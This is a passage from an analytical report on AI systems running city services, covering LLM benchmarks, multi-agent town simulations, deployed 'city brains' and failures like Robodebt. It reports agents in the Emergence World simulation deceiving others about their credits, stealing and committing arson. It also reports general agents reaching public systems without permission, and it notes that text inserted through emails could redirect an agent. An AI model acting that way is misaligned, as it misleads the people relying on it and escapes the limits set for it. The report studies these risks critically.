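| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

Reasoning lowered the rate for three of the four models and raised it slightly for Gemini 3 Flash. In GPT-4o, the values of power, achievement and stimulation often appeared in the reasoning but not in the reply, while security and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) carried over more often. Rakshit and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have taught the model to leave self-interested considerations out of its final answers.

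This weakens the case for auditing an agent by reading its reasoning, because a good consideration in the reasoning may not affect the decision. An agent could write that Harbour has many frail residents and then produce a rota that makes no allowance for them. Rakshit and colleagues also built a system of agents that finds and corrects mismatches, and it worked better on the final reply than on the reasoning, so a city would do better to check the rota than the reasoning behind it.

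The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The metrics treat any value a reply doesn't mention as neutral, so a short reply that gives kind advice without discussing kindness can count as a failure to encourage benevolence. The judge also made mistakes, and its agreement with human annotators was about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models followed a four-step prompt, so the result may not extend to models trained to reason at length.

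### Dividing work among twelve recipients

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models divide something scarce, which giving advice doesn't require. Each model played the mayor of a small town and handed out jobs to 12 workers. The workers were smaller language models, and the jobs were mathematics problems and factual questions that required several steps. According to the prompt, a worker earned a commission for every job it received, whether or not it succeeded. If it failed, the mayor could pass the job to another worker. The researchers grouped the questions so that the same workers tended to do well throughout. The mayor could therefore produce more by favouring those workers, but this left less work for the others.

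Each mayor's score was

(1 − Gini) × return on investment.

Return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by their total computing cost. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality. To calculate it, take the difference between the numbers of jobs that two workers received, ignoring the sign, and add up these differences over every pair of workers, counting each pair in both directions. With n workers and x̄ jobs each on average, the coefficient is

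G = (sum of differences) / (2n²x̄).

If four workers receive 4, 3, 2 and 1 jobs, the differences between pairs are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, or 20 if each pair is counted twice. The average is 2.5 jobs, so G is 20 / (2 × 16 × 2.5), or 0.25. G would be 0 if the jobs were shared equally and 0.75 if one worker received all ten. This maximum gets closer to 1 as the number of workers grows.

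If some of the workers share all the jobs equally and the rest get none, the fairness part of the score, 1 − G, is the fraction who got work. A fairness score of 0.5 among 12 workers means the jobs are divided as unequally as if six workers had equal shares and the other six had none.

Shi and colleagues also scored simple rules that use no language model. One gives each job to the worker who has had the fewest so far and breaks ties by return on investment. Another always favours the workers with the highest return so far.

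| Who chose the worker | Fairness (1 − Gini) | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: fewest jobs so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: highest return so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
| Grok 4 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

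Fifteen of the 20 models scored worse than random choice, and none did as well as either of the two simple rules. Greater general ability did not lead to better scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first place on a popular chatbot leaderboard but came 19th here.

Whether the models do better than random choice depends heavily on the scoring formula. Every model got a higher return than random choice and distributed the work less equally. Most models score below random choice when the two measures are multiplied, but a council that cared mainly about output would rank them above it. The prompt asked for work to be allocated "fairly and efficiently" without giving the formula, so a model with a low score may have balanced the two aims differently rather than failed to pursue them.

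Comparing a model with a rule that beats it on both measures avoids this problem. Grok 4's results were less equal than the fewest-jobs rule's and its return was lower, so it did worse however one weighs the two. The other 19 models got higher returns than the rule but less equal results, in some cases giving up a lot of equality for a small gain. GPT-5-High's return was 14% higher than the rule's, but its fairness score was less than half as large. Another simple rule, which chose among the six workers with the highest returns, scored 17.01, below every model.

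The weaker mayors may have relied too much on the workers' general test scores, which every mayor saw at the start. GPT-5-High's and Grok 4's job assignments correlated with those scores at 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for DeepSeek-V3-0324. In the example city, a similar agent would keep sending repairs to the contractor with the best reputation even after the control room's own records showed that another fixed more pumps for the money.

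### Threats, rewards and shorter answers

Shi and colleagues then added one of four messages to the prompt for ten of the models. One was a threat of penalties for high inequality, and another was a temptation that offered rewards for equal distribution. The third appealed to evidence and social norms, and the fourth presented fairness as worthwhile in itself.

| Message | Average change in fairness | Average change in return | Average change in score |
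|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | +0.08 | −6.26 | +1.52 |
| Temptation | +0.08 | −7.28 | +1.38 |
| Evidence and norms | +0.03 | −2.69 | +0.63 |
| Fairness as a value | +0.02 | −1.03 | +0.48 |

The models' responses varied widely around the averages. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.48 to 0.70 but cut its return from 71.8 to 53.2. It raised Grok 4's fairness by only 0.06 and lowered its overall score.

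Shi and colleagues compare the models to people, who also respond more to concrete consequences than to moral arguments. But a penalty for inequality also makes the researchers' goal clearer to the model. The experiment didn't test whether fairness would have risen just as much after a plain instruction to give every worker a similar number of jobs. Either way, one added passage changed who got work. A council could add such a passage to correct an agent's priorities, but anyone else who can insert text into its instructions could also change those priorities, including a contractor whose emails the agent reads.

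Most of the models shared things out less equally when their answers had to be shorter. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to below 0.5 when it had to justify each choice in a single sentence. This doesn't contradict Rakshit and colleagues, who measured whether replies matched stated values rather than how equally a model shared things out. But a city that caps its agent's output to save money might make the agent less even-handed, even if its objectives stay the same.

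### What the allocation score leaves out

The recipients in this benchmark were small language models, which are no better off for answering twelve questions than for answering two, so "welfare" was just a count of tasks. The count also treats all recipients' needs as the same. In the example city, most residents would probably prefer a plan that exempted hospitals, but it would have a worse Gini coefficient than one that cut everyone off equally. The benchmark also had no one who had to live with an allocation judge it.

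Return on investment is also an odd measure of public benefit. Shi and colleagues calculate a worker's cost from the length of its answers and its speed, so a small, quick model that is right half the time can look more efficient than a large one that is nearly always right. In the prompt, they tell the mayor that it will get information about each worker's cost, but the table they provide lists only test scores. The mayor had to learn the costs from feedback, which may help explain why some models relied on the test scores.

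Another limitation is that the researchers showed each mayor only the last three turns, to keep the prompts short. This is less serious than it sounds, because the feedback also included running totals of every worker's jobs, successes and costs, along with the current Gini coefficient, so the mayor could still see who had been left out.

The benchmark therefore measures the models' default balance between output and equality better than it measures their fitness to distribute public services. All 20 models date from 2025, and later models may balance the two differently. A city could rerun the test with its own services, replacing job counts with hours of outage and giving extra weight to vulnerable households. It should also test the simplest rule it would otherwise use, such as an equal rota. If that rule does better on the council's own measure, the city has no reason to pay for a language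 model to make the decision.

### Five towns of AI agents

Dividing jobs is a single task, scored after every move. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a much more open-ended experiment by their employer, an AI startup. They placed ten AI agents in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and left them there for 15 days. The agents could talk, write blogs, do research, trade credits and propose laws. Their energy drained constantly, and they died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on who deserved a grant.

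The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents punch one another, steal credits and burn down buildings. With 70% support for a proposal at the town hall, the agents could amend the constitution, redistribute resources or remove an agent. They had authority at the highest level because together they could change the town's aims and rules.

The researchers ran five such towns. In four, a single model drove all ten agents, and the fifth mixed all four models. The crime figures below count successful punches, thefts and acts of arson, and come from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The other columns come from Akkil and colleagues.

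| Model driving the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 352 | 12 | 15 |

The Grok town died out in about four days, amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents didn't do what they needed to survive and were all dead within a week. If a council compared the towns by crime alone, it would rank the GPT-5-mini town second. The Gemini town kept everyone alive, but crime rose steadily to the end.

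The Claude town had the best crime and survival figures but also the most confirmed deceptions, with 18. That total excludes 11 incidents that the agents had declared to be experiments. Typically, an agent said that it had no credits, was about to shut down and needed a credit from someone else, when the town's ledger showed that it still had credits to spend. The agents' instructions prohibited deception, and they broke this rule in ordinary conversation, which the crime count did not cover.

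Akkil and colleagues found such cases by having another language model read the logs, then checking its accusations against the records. This check removed many of them. In the mixed town, the records confirmed 12 of the model's 28 accusations of deception and contradicted 7. The other 9 could not be verified. Some of the false accusations were against agents who had truthfully reported a theft. A city that used one AI system to monitor another would also need independent records, such as meter readings, to check the monitor's accusations, and would still miss anything the monitor failed to flag.

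The Claude town's politics were also less healthy than its output of laws suggests. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour, even though their instructions were to weigh the pros and cons and not simply vote for everything. Emergence AI itself describes the pattern as a rubber stamp.

### How much the towns can show

None of the models in the simulated towns governed a separate population. In the single-model towns, the lawmakers, criminals and victims were all agents running the same model. The Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) nonetheless presented each town as controlled by a different model. The simulations show how groups of agents treat one another when resources are scarce, which is only limited evidence of how a single agent would treat a million human residents.

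The evidence is also thin. The company says it ran each town several times but doesn't give the number. It says the broad outcome was consistent for each model, although the figures varied. The published results come from one representative run per town. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, though the company has released its prompts and logs. The basic counts also differ between sources, with Akkil and colleagues reporting 237 violations in the mixed town and the company reporting 352 crimes.

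The instructions may have encouraged some of the disorder. Each agent had to keep up its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to do so, though it also described violence as criminal. Agents were instructed to favour action over talk. One character's job was to "manufacture productive conflict", and another had orders to take what it could. A model that treated the simulation as a game could behave differently in a control room. The prompt also identified them as AI agents in a place called Emergence World, so awareness of being tested could have affected the results.

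Apart from Claude Sonnet, the models were the "fast", "flash" and "mini" versions, and Grok ran without extended reasoning. Akkil and colleagues chose them to keep costs down. They warn that the companies' leading models might behave differently, and they do not claim to rank the models.

The most interesting finding is that agents may behave differently depending on their neighbours. Crimes made up 4.6% of the Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The company's report stresses the opposite change in Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves but took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. The crime data behind that claim consist of three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose assigned role was to take risks that others avoided. The fall in the Grok agents' crime rate is much larger, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, filling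 three of the ten roles, so a difference in roles could explain part of the fall.

If the effect is real, it matters for a city that buys software from several suppliers. The example city might have one company's agent managing the power supply and another's managing the pumps. Each could pass its tests alone but behave badly when paired with the other. For example, both might overstate their need for backup power. Akkil and colleagues recommend testing agents in the combinations in which they will work. They also recommend having software block forbidden actions instead of relying on instructions, and the results from the towns support this second recommendation more directly. All the agents were told not to burn buildings, but some did anyway because the command was available.

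### Whether simulated residents can stand in for people

A city might also want to use such towns to try out a policy on simulated residents before imposing it on real ones. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) checks unusually carefully whether these residents behave like people. The researchers modelled the lakeside district of Pokhara, a city in Nepal, with 762 real business locations and 100 AI agents who worked, shopped and ran some of the businesses. The simulation recorded every rupee, so the researchers could trace where money went. They analysed 91 runs, most of which covered two simulated weeks.

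In one experiment, 20 of the 100 agents, chosen at random, received 5,000 rupees each. About 13 simulated days later they still had 96.7% of it, implying they had spent 3.3%. In a direct comparison of purchases, agents with the grant spent an average of 2,096 rupees afterwards and the others 1,896, a difference of 200 rupees, or 4% of the grant. Neither estimate was statistically distinguishable from zero. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall, according to the economic studies that Regmi and colleagues cite.

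An error of that size could reverse a policy decision. Suppose the example city considers paying 1,000 Harbour households 5,000 each in compensation after a long power cut, partly to help local shops recover. Simulated residents like those in Pokhara would spend between 165,000 and 200,000 of the 5 million. Real households, at the usual rates, would spend between 1 million and 2.5 million, so a council relying on the simulation might reject a scheme that would have worked.

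The comparison with human households may exaggerate the difference, because thirteen days is a short time to spend a windfall. The test also used only one model, Qwen3.8-27B. But the agents were unlike people in other ways too. When the researchers increased tourist arrivals twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.6 times, yet wages barely moved and owners changed only about 0.3% of their menu prices. Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation's design partly explains why so few prices changed. They did not test whether owners would have raised wages if reminded that they could.

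The agents also failed to learn from a simple obstacle. Between 94% and 97% of their invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software capped the number of conversations. They received thousands of plain messages explaining the cap but kept sending invitations at much the same rate, whereas a real resident would eventually have given up or tried another way to make contact.

The choice of model had more influence than anything else the researchers varied. Replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b, with the same town and starting conditions, changed every outcome they measured. The median agent's wealth fell by 22.9%, and the share of agents who moved between wealth bands rose by 62.4%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on the economy, though with only six matched pairs of runs the researchers could have missed one. Outcomes also varied widely in Emergence World, where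 the towns differed only in the model and ended anywhere from full survival to extinction. If a forecast about Harbour changes when the city switches supplier, the forecast depends at least partly on the model.

How long a simulation runs can also change its conclusion. After two weeks, the agents' ranking by wealth was almost the same as at the start, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation fell to 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped after two weeks would have concluded that the poor stay poor, when the ranking was slowly changing. Harm can build up slowly too, so the least-loss plan for power cuts might look harmless in a two-week trial but drive shops out of Harbour within a year.

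Simulated residents are also likely to disagree too little. The ten models that Huang and colleagues tested made almost identical choices on thousands of dilemmas, while the people in the study often had opposing priorities. The 98% approval rate in the Claude town suggests that giving each agent a different job and personality doesn't necessarily solve this. Simulated residents of Harbour, Hill and Centre could therefore agree on a plan that the districts' real residents would disagree about.

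These towns can still help find faults that don't depend on realistic residents, such as a rota that cuts off the same district twice or an agent that runs out of valid commands. Before using a simulation to predict how people will behave, a council could have it reproduce a past event, such as the last rise in water charges, and compare the result with the city's records. The council would need to repeat the comparison whenever the model changed.

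## What deployed city systems have been shown to do

A council will also want results from cities where AI already runs services, because simulated residents can't show how real ones will fare. Several cities have published such results. Most of these results are about vehicle speeds, and most come from the system's operator or vendor.

### How a city brain works

A "city brain" is a platform that pools data from many parts of a city and uses AI to recommend or take actions. The best-known example began in Hangzhou, an eastern Chinese city of seven million people where the technology company Alibaba is based. According to Caprotti and Liu (2020), in *Platform urbanism and the Chinese smart city*, the city administration asked for help with its traffic in April 2016, and the project officially started that October.

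The system works in four stages:

1. Cameras and traffic lights supply data on the roads. Alibaba Cloud's *City Brain* also lists the navigation service AutoNavi and the traffic police's social media accounts as sources.
2. A cloud platform brings the data together, so that one program can use records from several departments.
3. Software recognises events such as hit-and-runs and predicts what will happen next.
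4. The platform changes the signal timings, or alerts somebody who can deal with the problem.

Ambulance priority uses all four stages. According to *打造城市大脑,120一呼即到的日子来了* (Andrew, 2017), when an ambulance station takes a call, the platform calculates the signal timings along the route and tracks the ambulance by satellite positioning. It turns each light green early enough for the cars in front to clear the junction, then restores the normal timings after the ambulance passes.

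By 2018, Hangzhou's City Brain covered 1,300 traffic lights, about a quarter of the crossroads in three districts. It also sent alerts to the smartphones of 200 traffic officers without a human dispatcher. It therefore had authority to operate services as well as advise on them.

### Where Hangzhou's figures come from

Andrew reports that when the traffic module started work in the centre of Xiaoshan district in September 2016, average speeds rose by only 3% to 5%, though by 11% on some stretches. Alibaba later claimed an increase of 15.3%. Alibaba Cloud gives a rounded figure of 15% for roads in Xiaoshan with automated signals, while Hangzhou Municipal Government reports in *Hangzhou City Brain makes life easier* (2020) that 104 intelligent traffic lights there get cars through junctions 15% faster. The 15% figure covers one district, and neither the company nor the city explains how it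 was calculated.

The 15% figure has also changed from a rise in speed to a cut in journey time, which is how China Story (2019) reports it. A 15% rise in speed shortens a journey by only about 13%, because 1/1.15 is about 0.87. The difference is small, but it suggests that people repeated the number without checking what it measured.

The claim that City Brain halved ambulance times goes back at least to a single demonstration. Andrew reports that in October 2017, at an event to publicise the project, an ambulance drove nearly 7 kilometres through Xiaoshan. It received priority 21 times, averaged 36 kilometres an hour and saved 854 seconds, or about 14 minutes. At that speed the trip takes about 12 minutes, so it would normally have taken about 26.

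*Tech-savvy Hangzhou tries out new 'City Brain'* (Li, 2018), an advertorial in China Daily, describes what is probably the same run, on the same road with the same 21 traffic lights. In this version, the ambulance took 14 minutes, compared with nearly half an hour normally. Both versions support a police officer's statement, quoted by China Story, that the ambulance took half the usual time. In January 2019, CNN (2019) reported Alibaba's much broader claim that the platform let ambulances and fire engines reach emergencies in half the time.

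Alibaba may have had more evidence than that one run. Li mentions over 60 field tests in Xiaoshan and says that the "efficiency" of emergency vehicles rose by 50%, saving an average of seven minutes. Alibaba Cloud gives the same two numbers but describes the 50% as a cut in response time. These claims aren't equivalent, since a vehicle that travels 50% faster saves a third of its journey time. Li also doesn't say whether the averages come from tests or real emergencies. None of these accounts covers how long other traffic waited at the 21 junctions, or whether more patients survived.

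Claims about Hangzhou's place in congestion rankings conflict as well:

| Reported position | Date or period | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 57th most congested in China | Over two years | An unnamed ranking |
| From the top three to 48th in China | Within a year, from 2015 | The city government |
| 16th most congested in the world | Published in February 2017 | TomTom, a navigation company |

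CNN and the Yicai Global article *AliCloud Extends Smart City Platform to Emergency Services in Hangzhou* both report the fall from fifth to 57th, though neither names the ranking. Caprotti and Liu cite the same numbers from a 2020 report to a US congressional commission, but the exact match suggests the numbers were more likely repeated than measured again.

Only the TomTom figure is clearly independent of Alibaba and the city. The World Economic Forum's *These are the most congested cities in the world* (2017) reports TomTom's congestion level for Hangzhou as 43%, meaning a 30-minute trip on empty roads took about 43 minutes. TomTom published the figure only months after City Brain started, so it can't show whether the system worked and is at best a baseline for comparison.

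Amap, AutoNavi's map service, publishes reports on congestion in China's main cities, which are another possible source of rankings but a less independent one. *2025年Q2中国主要城市交通分析报告* (2025) acknowledges that the analysis runs on Alibaba Cloud's software, and City Brain uses AutoNavi data. Even a neutral ranking would be weak evidence, because a city can move down the list when traffic elsewhere gets worse.

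*Future Cities Advisory Outlook 2025* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), published under the name of UN-Habitat, the UN agency for towns and cities, presents City Brain as a model for cities worldwide. Its principal author, Jian Wang, founded Alibaba Cloud and helped launch City Brain, so the UN's name on the report doesn't settle what City Brain has been shown to do.

Caprotti and Liu, of the University of Exeter, give a more detached account, based on interviews with 11 technology executives, five city officials and two taxi drivers. They didn't measure traffic themselves. They criticise Alibaba for judging success over days or weeks, mainly by whether the technical components worked, and for leaving out wider economic, social and cultural effects. One driver told them that a camera could misread a person walking around his car as evidence that he had been rude to a passenger, for which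 he would lose three licence points and be fined 100 yuan. Alibaba reports 95% accuracy on more than 2,500 incidents a day. If that means one report in 20 is wrong, the system makes about 125 mistakes a day, which average traffic speeds would not show.

### What traffic evaluations count

Surtrac, Pittsburgh's adaptive traffic signal system, has a published evaluation with a clearer method. Each junction plans its signal timings around the vehicles it detects and sends neighbouring junctions a forecast of its outgoing traffic. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *Smart Urban Signal Networks*, tested Surtrac at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighbourhood by timing drives along set routes, first under the existing signal control and then under Surtrac. Travel time fell by about 25% and waiting time by about 40%.

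The researchers who tested the Surtrac traffic signals had also developed them, and a before-and-after comparison can pick up changes in traffic unrelated to the signals. But readers can see what the researchers compared, and another team could repeat the drives. The results cover people in cars on the chosen routes, so they don't show whether anyone waited longer to cross on foot.

A single adjustment can benefit some road users at the expense of others. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI-powered traffic management eases congestion in Shanghai* (2025) describes a junction where an AI system lengthened the east–west green phase and shortened the north–south one. Average speed rose by 14.4% and stops per vehicle fell by 10.6%, even though traffic grew by 3.3%. The city doesn't give separate figures for the two directions.

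Suppose 800 drivers an hour go east–west and each saves 10 seconds, while 200 go north–south and each loses 30. The average driver saves

(800 × 10 − 200 × 30) / 1,000 = 2 seconds.

The average has improved, but a fifth of the drivers are delayed by an extra half a minute. If the north–south road is the way out of Harbour, the same people will be delayed every morning. The change may still be worthwhile, but the council can't judge that from the average.

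A faster service may also fail its passengers, since people who arrive on time can miss a bus that leaves early. San José, a Californian city of about one million people, uses AI to give buses priority. Albergotti (2025), in *How San Jose's mayor is using AI to speed up transportation, government*, reports that buses were running ahead of schedule when Mayor Matt Mahan rode one to see the results, and that he joked that he welcomed the problem.

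Someone who reaches the stop on time and finds the bus gone may see it differently. Suppose buses run every 20 minutes and one leaves two minutes early. Its 30 passengers save a total of 60 minutes, but if three people miss it because it left early and the next one is on time, they lose a total of 60 minutes. A measure of bus speed would include only the gain. The city could fix this by holding early buses at stops or rewriting the timetable. Mahan's ride is an anecdote, so it can't show how often buses ran early or how many people missed them.

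### Newer systems and their authority

Recent systems do more than time traffic signals. In Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, an AI agent called Long Xiao Er helped emergency services prepare for Typhoon Noul in July 2026. It combined weather data, sensor readings and reports from the public to monitor low-lying areas. It analysed more than 740,000 images, flagged over 900 abnormal incidents and sent more than 2,800 early warnings to front-line staff.

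Those figures come from Simon Zhou, a vice-president of Huawei, in partner content published by Airport Technology. They measure the agent's activity, but to judge its performance a council would need to know how many of the 900 incidents were real, how many floods the agent missed and how much sooner staff acted because of its warnings. Zhou credits the agent with a shift from reactive rescue to prediction and automated response, but the preparations he describes still depended on people acting on its warnings.

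Zhou also described a fully autonomous procedure in Shenzhen for detecting and dealing with unlicensed street traders. If the procedure issues orders or penalties without human review, the software is deciding individual cases, which gives it much more authority than issuing a flood warning does.

Guangzhou had 20 government AI agents in use by the time of the same Huawei event and planned to have 50 by the end of 2026. One assists 26,000 public servants in 55 agencies. Another handles requests to the city's hotline and has cut the time needed to route a request to the right team from an hour to seconds. More than 69% of requests are resolved at first contact. Faster routing is useful only if the request goes to a team that fixes the problem. Mohammed Ashgar, who heads a Saudi centre for monitoring city operations, said at the event that cities must check that teams took the correct action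 and that the problem is gone.

Hangzhou has also added agents that deal directly with residents. China Services Info's *Hangzhou launches City Brain 3.0, advancing smart governance* describes a mental health service with 1.8 million users and a virtual police officer that explains household registration. Another tool has issued 2,434 risk alerts across 1,743 geological survey projects. These counts don't show whether anyone's health improved or how many alerts were false.

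Hong Kong's AI City Brain is at an earlier stage. The Standard (2026) reports that the project's task force, under Chief Secretary Chan Kwok-ki, first met on 4 December 2026. The government wants a basic version for severe weather before the 2027 typhoon season and the rest of the first phase in early 2028. Data from its public hotline should follow by the third quarter of 2028.

Secretary for Security Chris Tang says the software will aid analysis, not replace human judgement (The Standard, *AI recommendations will be human-validated under ‘AI city brain’ system*, 2026). The HK$200 million first phase will combine existing data from around 30 government bodies, forecast floods and recommend responses for people to validate. It will also replace the manual review of camera footage, drain blockages and traffic. That could weaken the human check, because officials who no longer look at the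 original evidence have less basis for rejecting a bad recommendation.

According to World Journal's *香港管控治理風險 AI城市大腦「香港仔」先試行 從極端天氣著手*, Hong Kong Chief Executive John Lee said that an AI model for assessing landslide risk was over 95% accurate on past data. High accuracy can be nearly worthless when the event is rare. If one slope in 100 fails during a storm, a model that always predicts "no landslide" is 99% accurate but misses every landslide. Officials also need to know what share of real landslides the model predicted and how many of its warnings were false.

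The accounts of these systems support the following levels of authority:

| System | What it does | Level of authority |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou's traffic system | Changes signals and dispatches officers | Operate |
| Surtrac | Times signals | Operate |
| Longgang's typhoon agent | Flags incidents and warns staff | Advise |
| Guangzhou's office agent | Assists public servants | Advise |
| Guangzhou's hotline agent | Sends requests to teams | Operate |
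| Shenzhen's street-trader procedure | Detects and deals with traders | Possibly decide cases |
| Hong Kong's AI City Brain (planned) | Recommends responses to emergencies | Advise |

None of the accounts describes a system that chooses its own targets, so the evidence from deployed systems has little bearing on whether a city could safely let one do so.

### Governance and unauthorised access

Few cities have rules made specifically for these systems. *Global assessment of Responsible AI in cities* (Ben Dhaou, Isagah and colleagues, 2024) presents 70 case studies collected for UN-Habitat. Only three of the cities, including Hong Kong and Barcelona, had dedicated measures for governing AI. Most of the others relied mainly on national AI strategies.

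The researchers also ran a survey that drew 118 responses. Only 15% of cities that had piloted or introduced AI had a clear framework for governing it, while 35% of cities still planning to adopt AI reported a dedicated framework. Among cities with AI already in service, 72% left AI governance to the bodies that oversee their ordinary information technology, and 38% tracked their models' performance.

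The case studies aren't a random sample, so the three-in-70 figure can't be generalized to the world's cities. It also shows only whether measures existed, not whether they worked. A city without its own rules may still be subject to strict national law. The 38% figure is more worrying in practice, because a city that doesn't track its model's performance may learn of a decline only when residents complain.

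Hong Kong is now extending its rules to agents. *AI risk working group convenes* (2026), a government announcement, lists seven planned actions, including guidelines on managing agents and an examination of who is legally liable when an automated product causes an accident.

Such guidelines became more urgent in 2026, when language model agents reached public systems without permission, including the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. These incidents show that an agent may be able to reach more than its formal level of authority allows. They don't show how often agents overstep their limits, and they involved general agents rather than the traffic and flood systems described above. Unlike a signal controller, which can only choose among the settings its engineers provide, a general agent with internet access and software tools can try routes that nobody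 listed. If the example city connects such an agent to its pumps, an instruction to "advise only" is not enough. The agent should have no password or network connection that would let it send a command.

### Ordinary days and rare events

Observation can give good evidence about ordinary service if the comparison is fair. The example city could switch between its old and new signal timings every week for several months. Weather, school terms and road works would then affect both about equally, so any difference in journey times would mostly come from the timings. This would be stronger evidence than a single demonstration or a change in a national ranking.

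To find out who is worse off, the city would have to record more than vehicles. It could publish waiting times separately for Harbour, Hill and Centre, count people on foot and on buses, and report the longest delays as well as the average. Even then, the results would cover only the outcomes the council had chosen to measure. Residents might care more about safe crossings or quiet nights than about saving two minutes, and sensors can't measure how much they care about each.

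Performance in rare events is harder to assess because a city can't observe enough of them. Suppose the example city's flood system gets through ten severe storms without a serious mistake. A system with a 26% chance of a serious mistake in each storm would still have about a 5% chance of that record. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of a serious mistake is below 5% per storm, the city would need 59 severe storms in a row without one. At three a year, that would take almost 20 years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the software several times by then.

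## Cases in which automated authority failed or stayed nominal

Investigators in a public inquiry can obtain internal documents and question the officials responsible, so they can find out why a system went wrong, which performance figures rarely show. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal both led to such inquiries. Amsterdam stopped its welfare-fraud model, Smart Check, after a pilot. Albania called an AI system a minister and promised it power over public contracts, but 14 months later it still did not have that power.

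### Robodebt and averaged income

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals from employers. The software spread each total evenly over the period of employment, which the employer might have recorded as the whole year, and compared the result with what the person had declared.

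Suppose someone earns A$13,000 over 13 fortnights, loses the job and claims benefits for the next 13:

| | First 13 fortnights | Next 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Claims benefits? | No | Yes |

The person correctly declares no income while on benefits, but the average shows A$500 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates an overpayment of

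0.5 × (500 − 100) × 13 = A$2,600.

None of that money is owed. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but people often claim benefits because their income has stopped or become irregular.

The department could have asked employers for the missing details, but it asked recipients to explain the discrepancy, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier, and used the average if they did not. The Federal Court later put the debts wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more.

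The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) was a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Its *Report* called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from recipients who had suffered fear and shame, and from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that calculating debts from averaged income did not fit social security law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not disclose this. Recipients complained publicly from late 2016. In 2017, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals began ruling that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and because rulings at that level were unpublished, other recipients could not easily learn of them. The department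 kept using averages until November 2019, more than four years after the 2015 pilot, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

A simple check against payslips would have revealed the error. Even if only one debt in ten had been false, a random sample of 30 would have had a 96% chance of including at least one false debt. But more checking would not have been enough, because the lawyers and the tribunal had both found the fault but had no power to stop the scheme, and the officials who could stop it let it continue.

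### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a risk classification model to help decide which applications for childcare allowance to check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and scored each new one for the risk that it contained errors. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International (2021) reports in *Xenophobic Machines* that these officials received no explanation of why a score was high.

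One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Foreign nationals living legally in the Netherlands can qualify for the allowance, so being foreign is not evidence of a mistake. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

Checks guided by a model like this can also seem to confirm its bias. Suppose 5% of applications contain errors among Dutch and foreign applicants alike. If officials check 200 applications from foreigners and 40 from Dutch citizens, they will find about ten with errors in the first group and two in the second. Anyone who compares only these totals will think foreigners make more mistakes, although the rate is the same. The administration could have detected this bias by checking a random sample of applications and comparing error rates between groups.

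The model affected who came under scrutiny, but it did not set the penalty. Under the tax administration's strict reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the whole allowance. A family that had received €10,000 and could not account for €200 might have to repay all of it. Some parents went deeply into debt, and tens of thousands of families eventually qualified for compensation. The administration also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, so a family could come under suspicion without a high score from the model.

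In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the administration's treatment of one such group of parents, whose allowances officials had stopped three years earlier. Journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, along with several members of parliament, then uncovered much more. The highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

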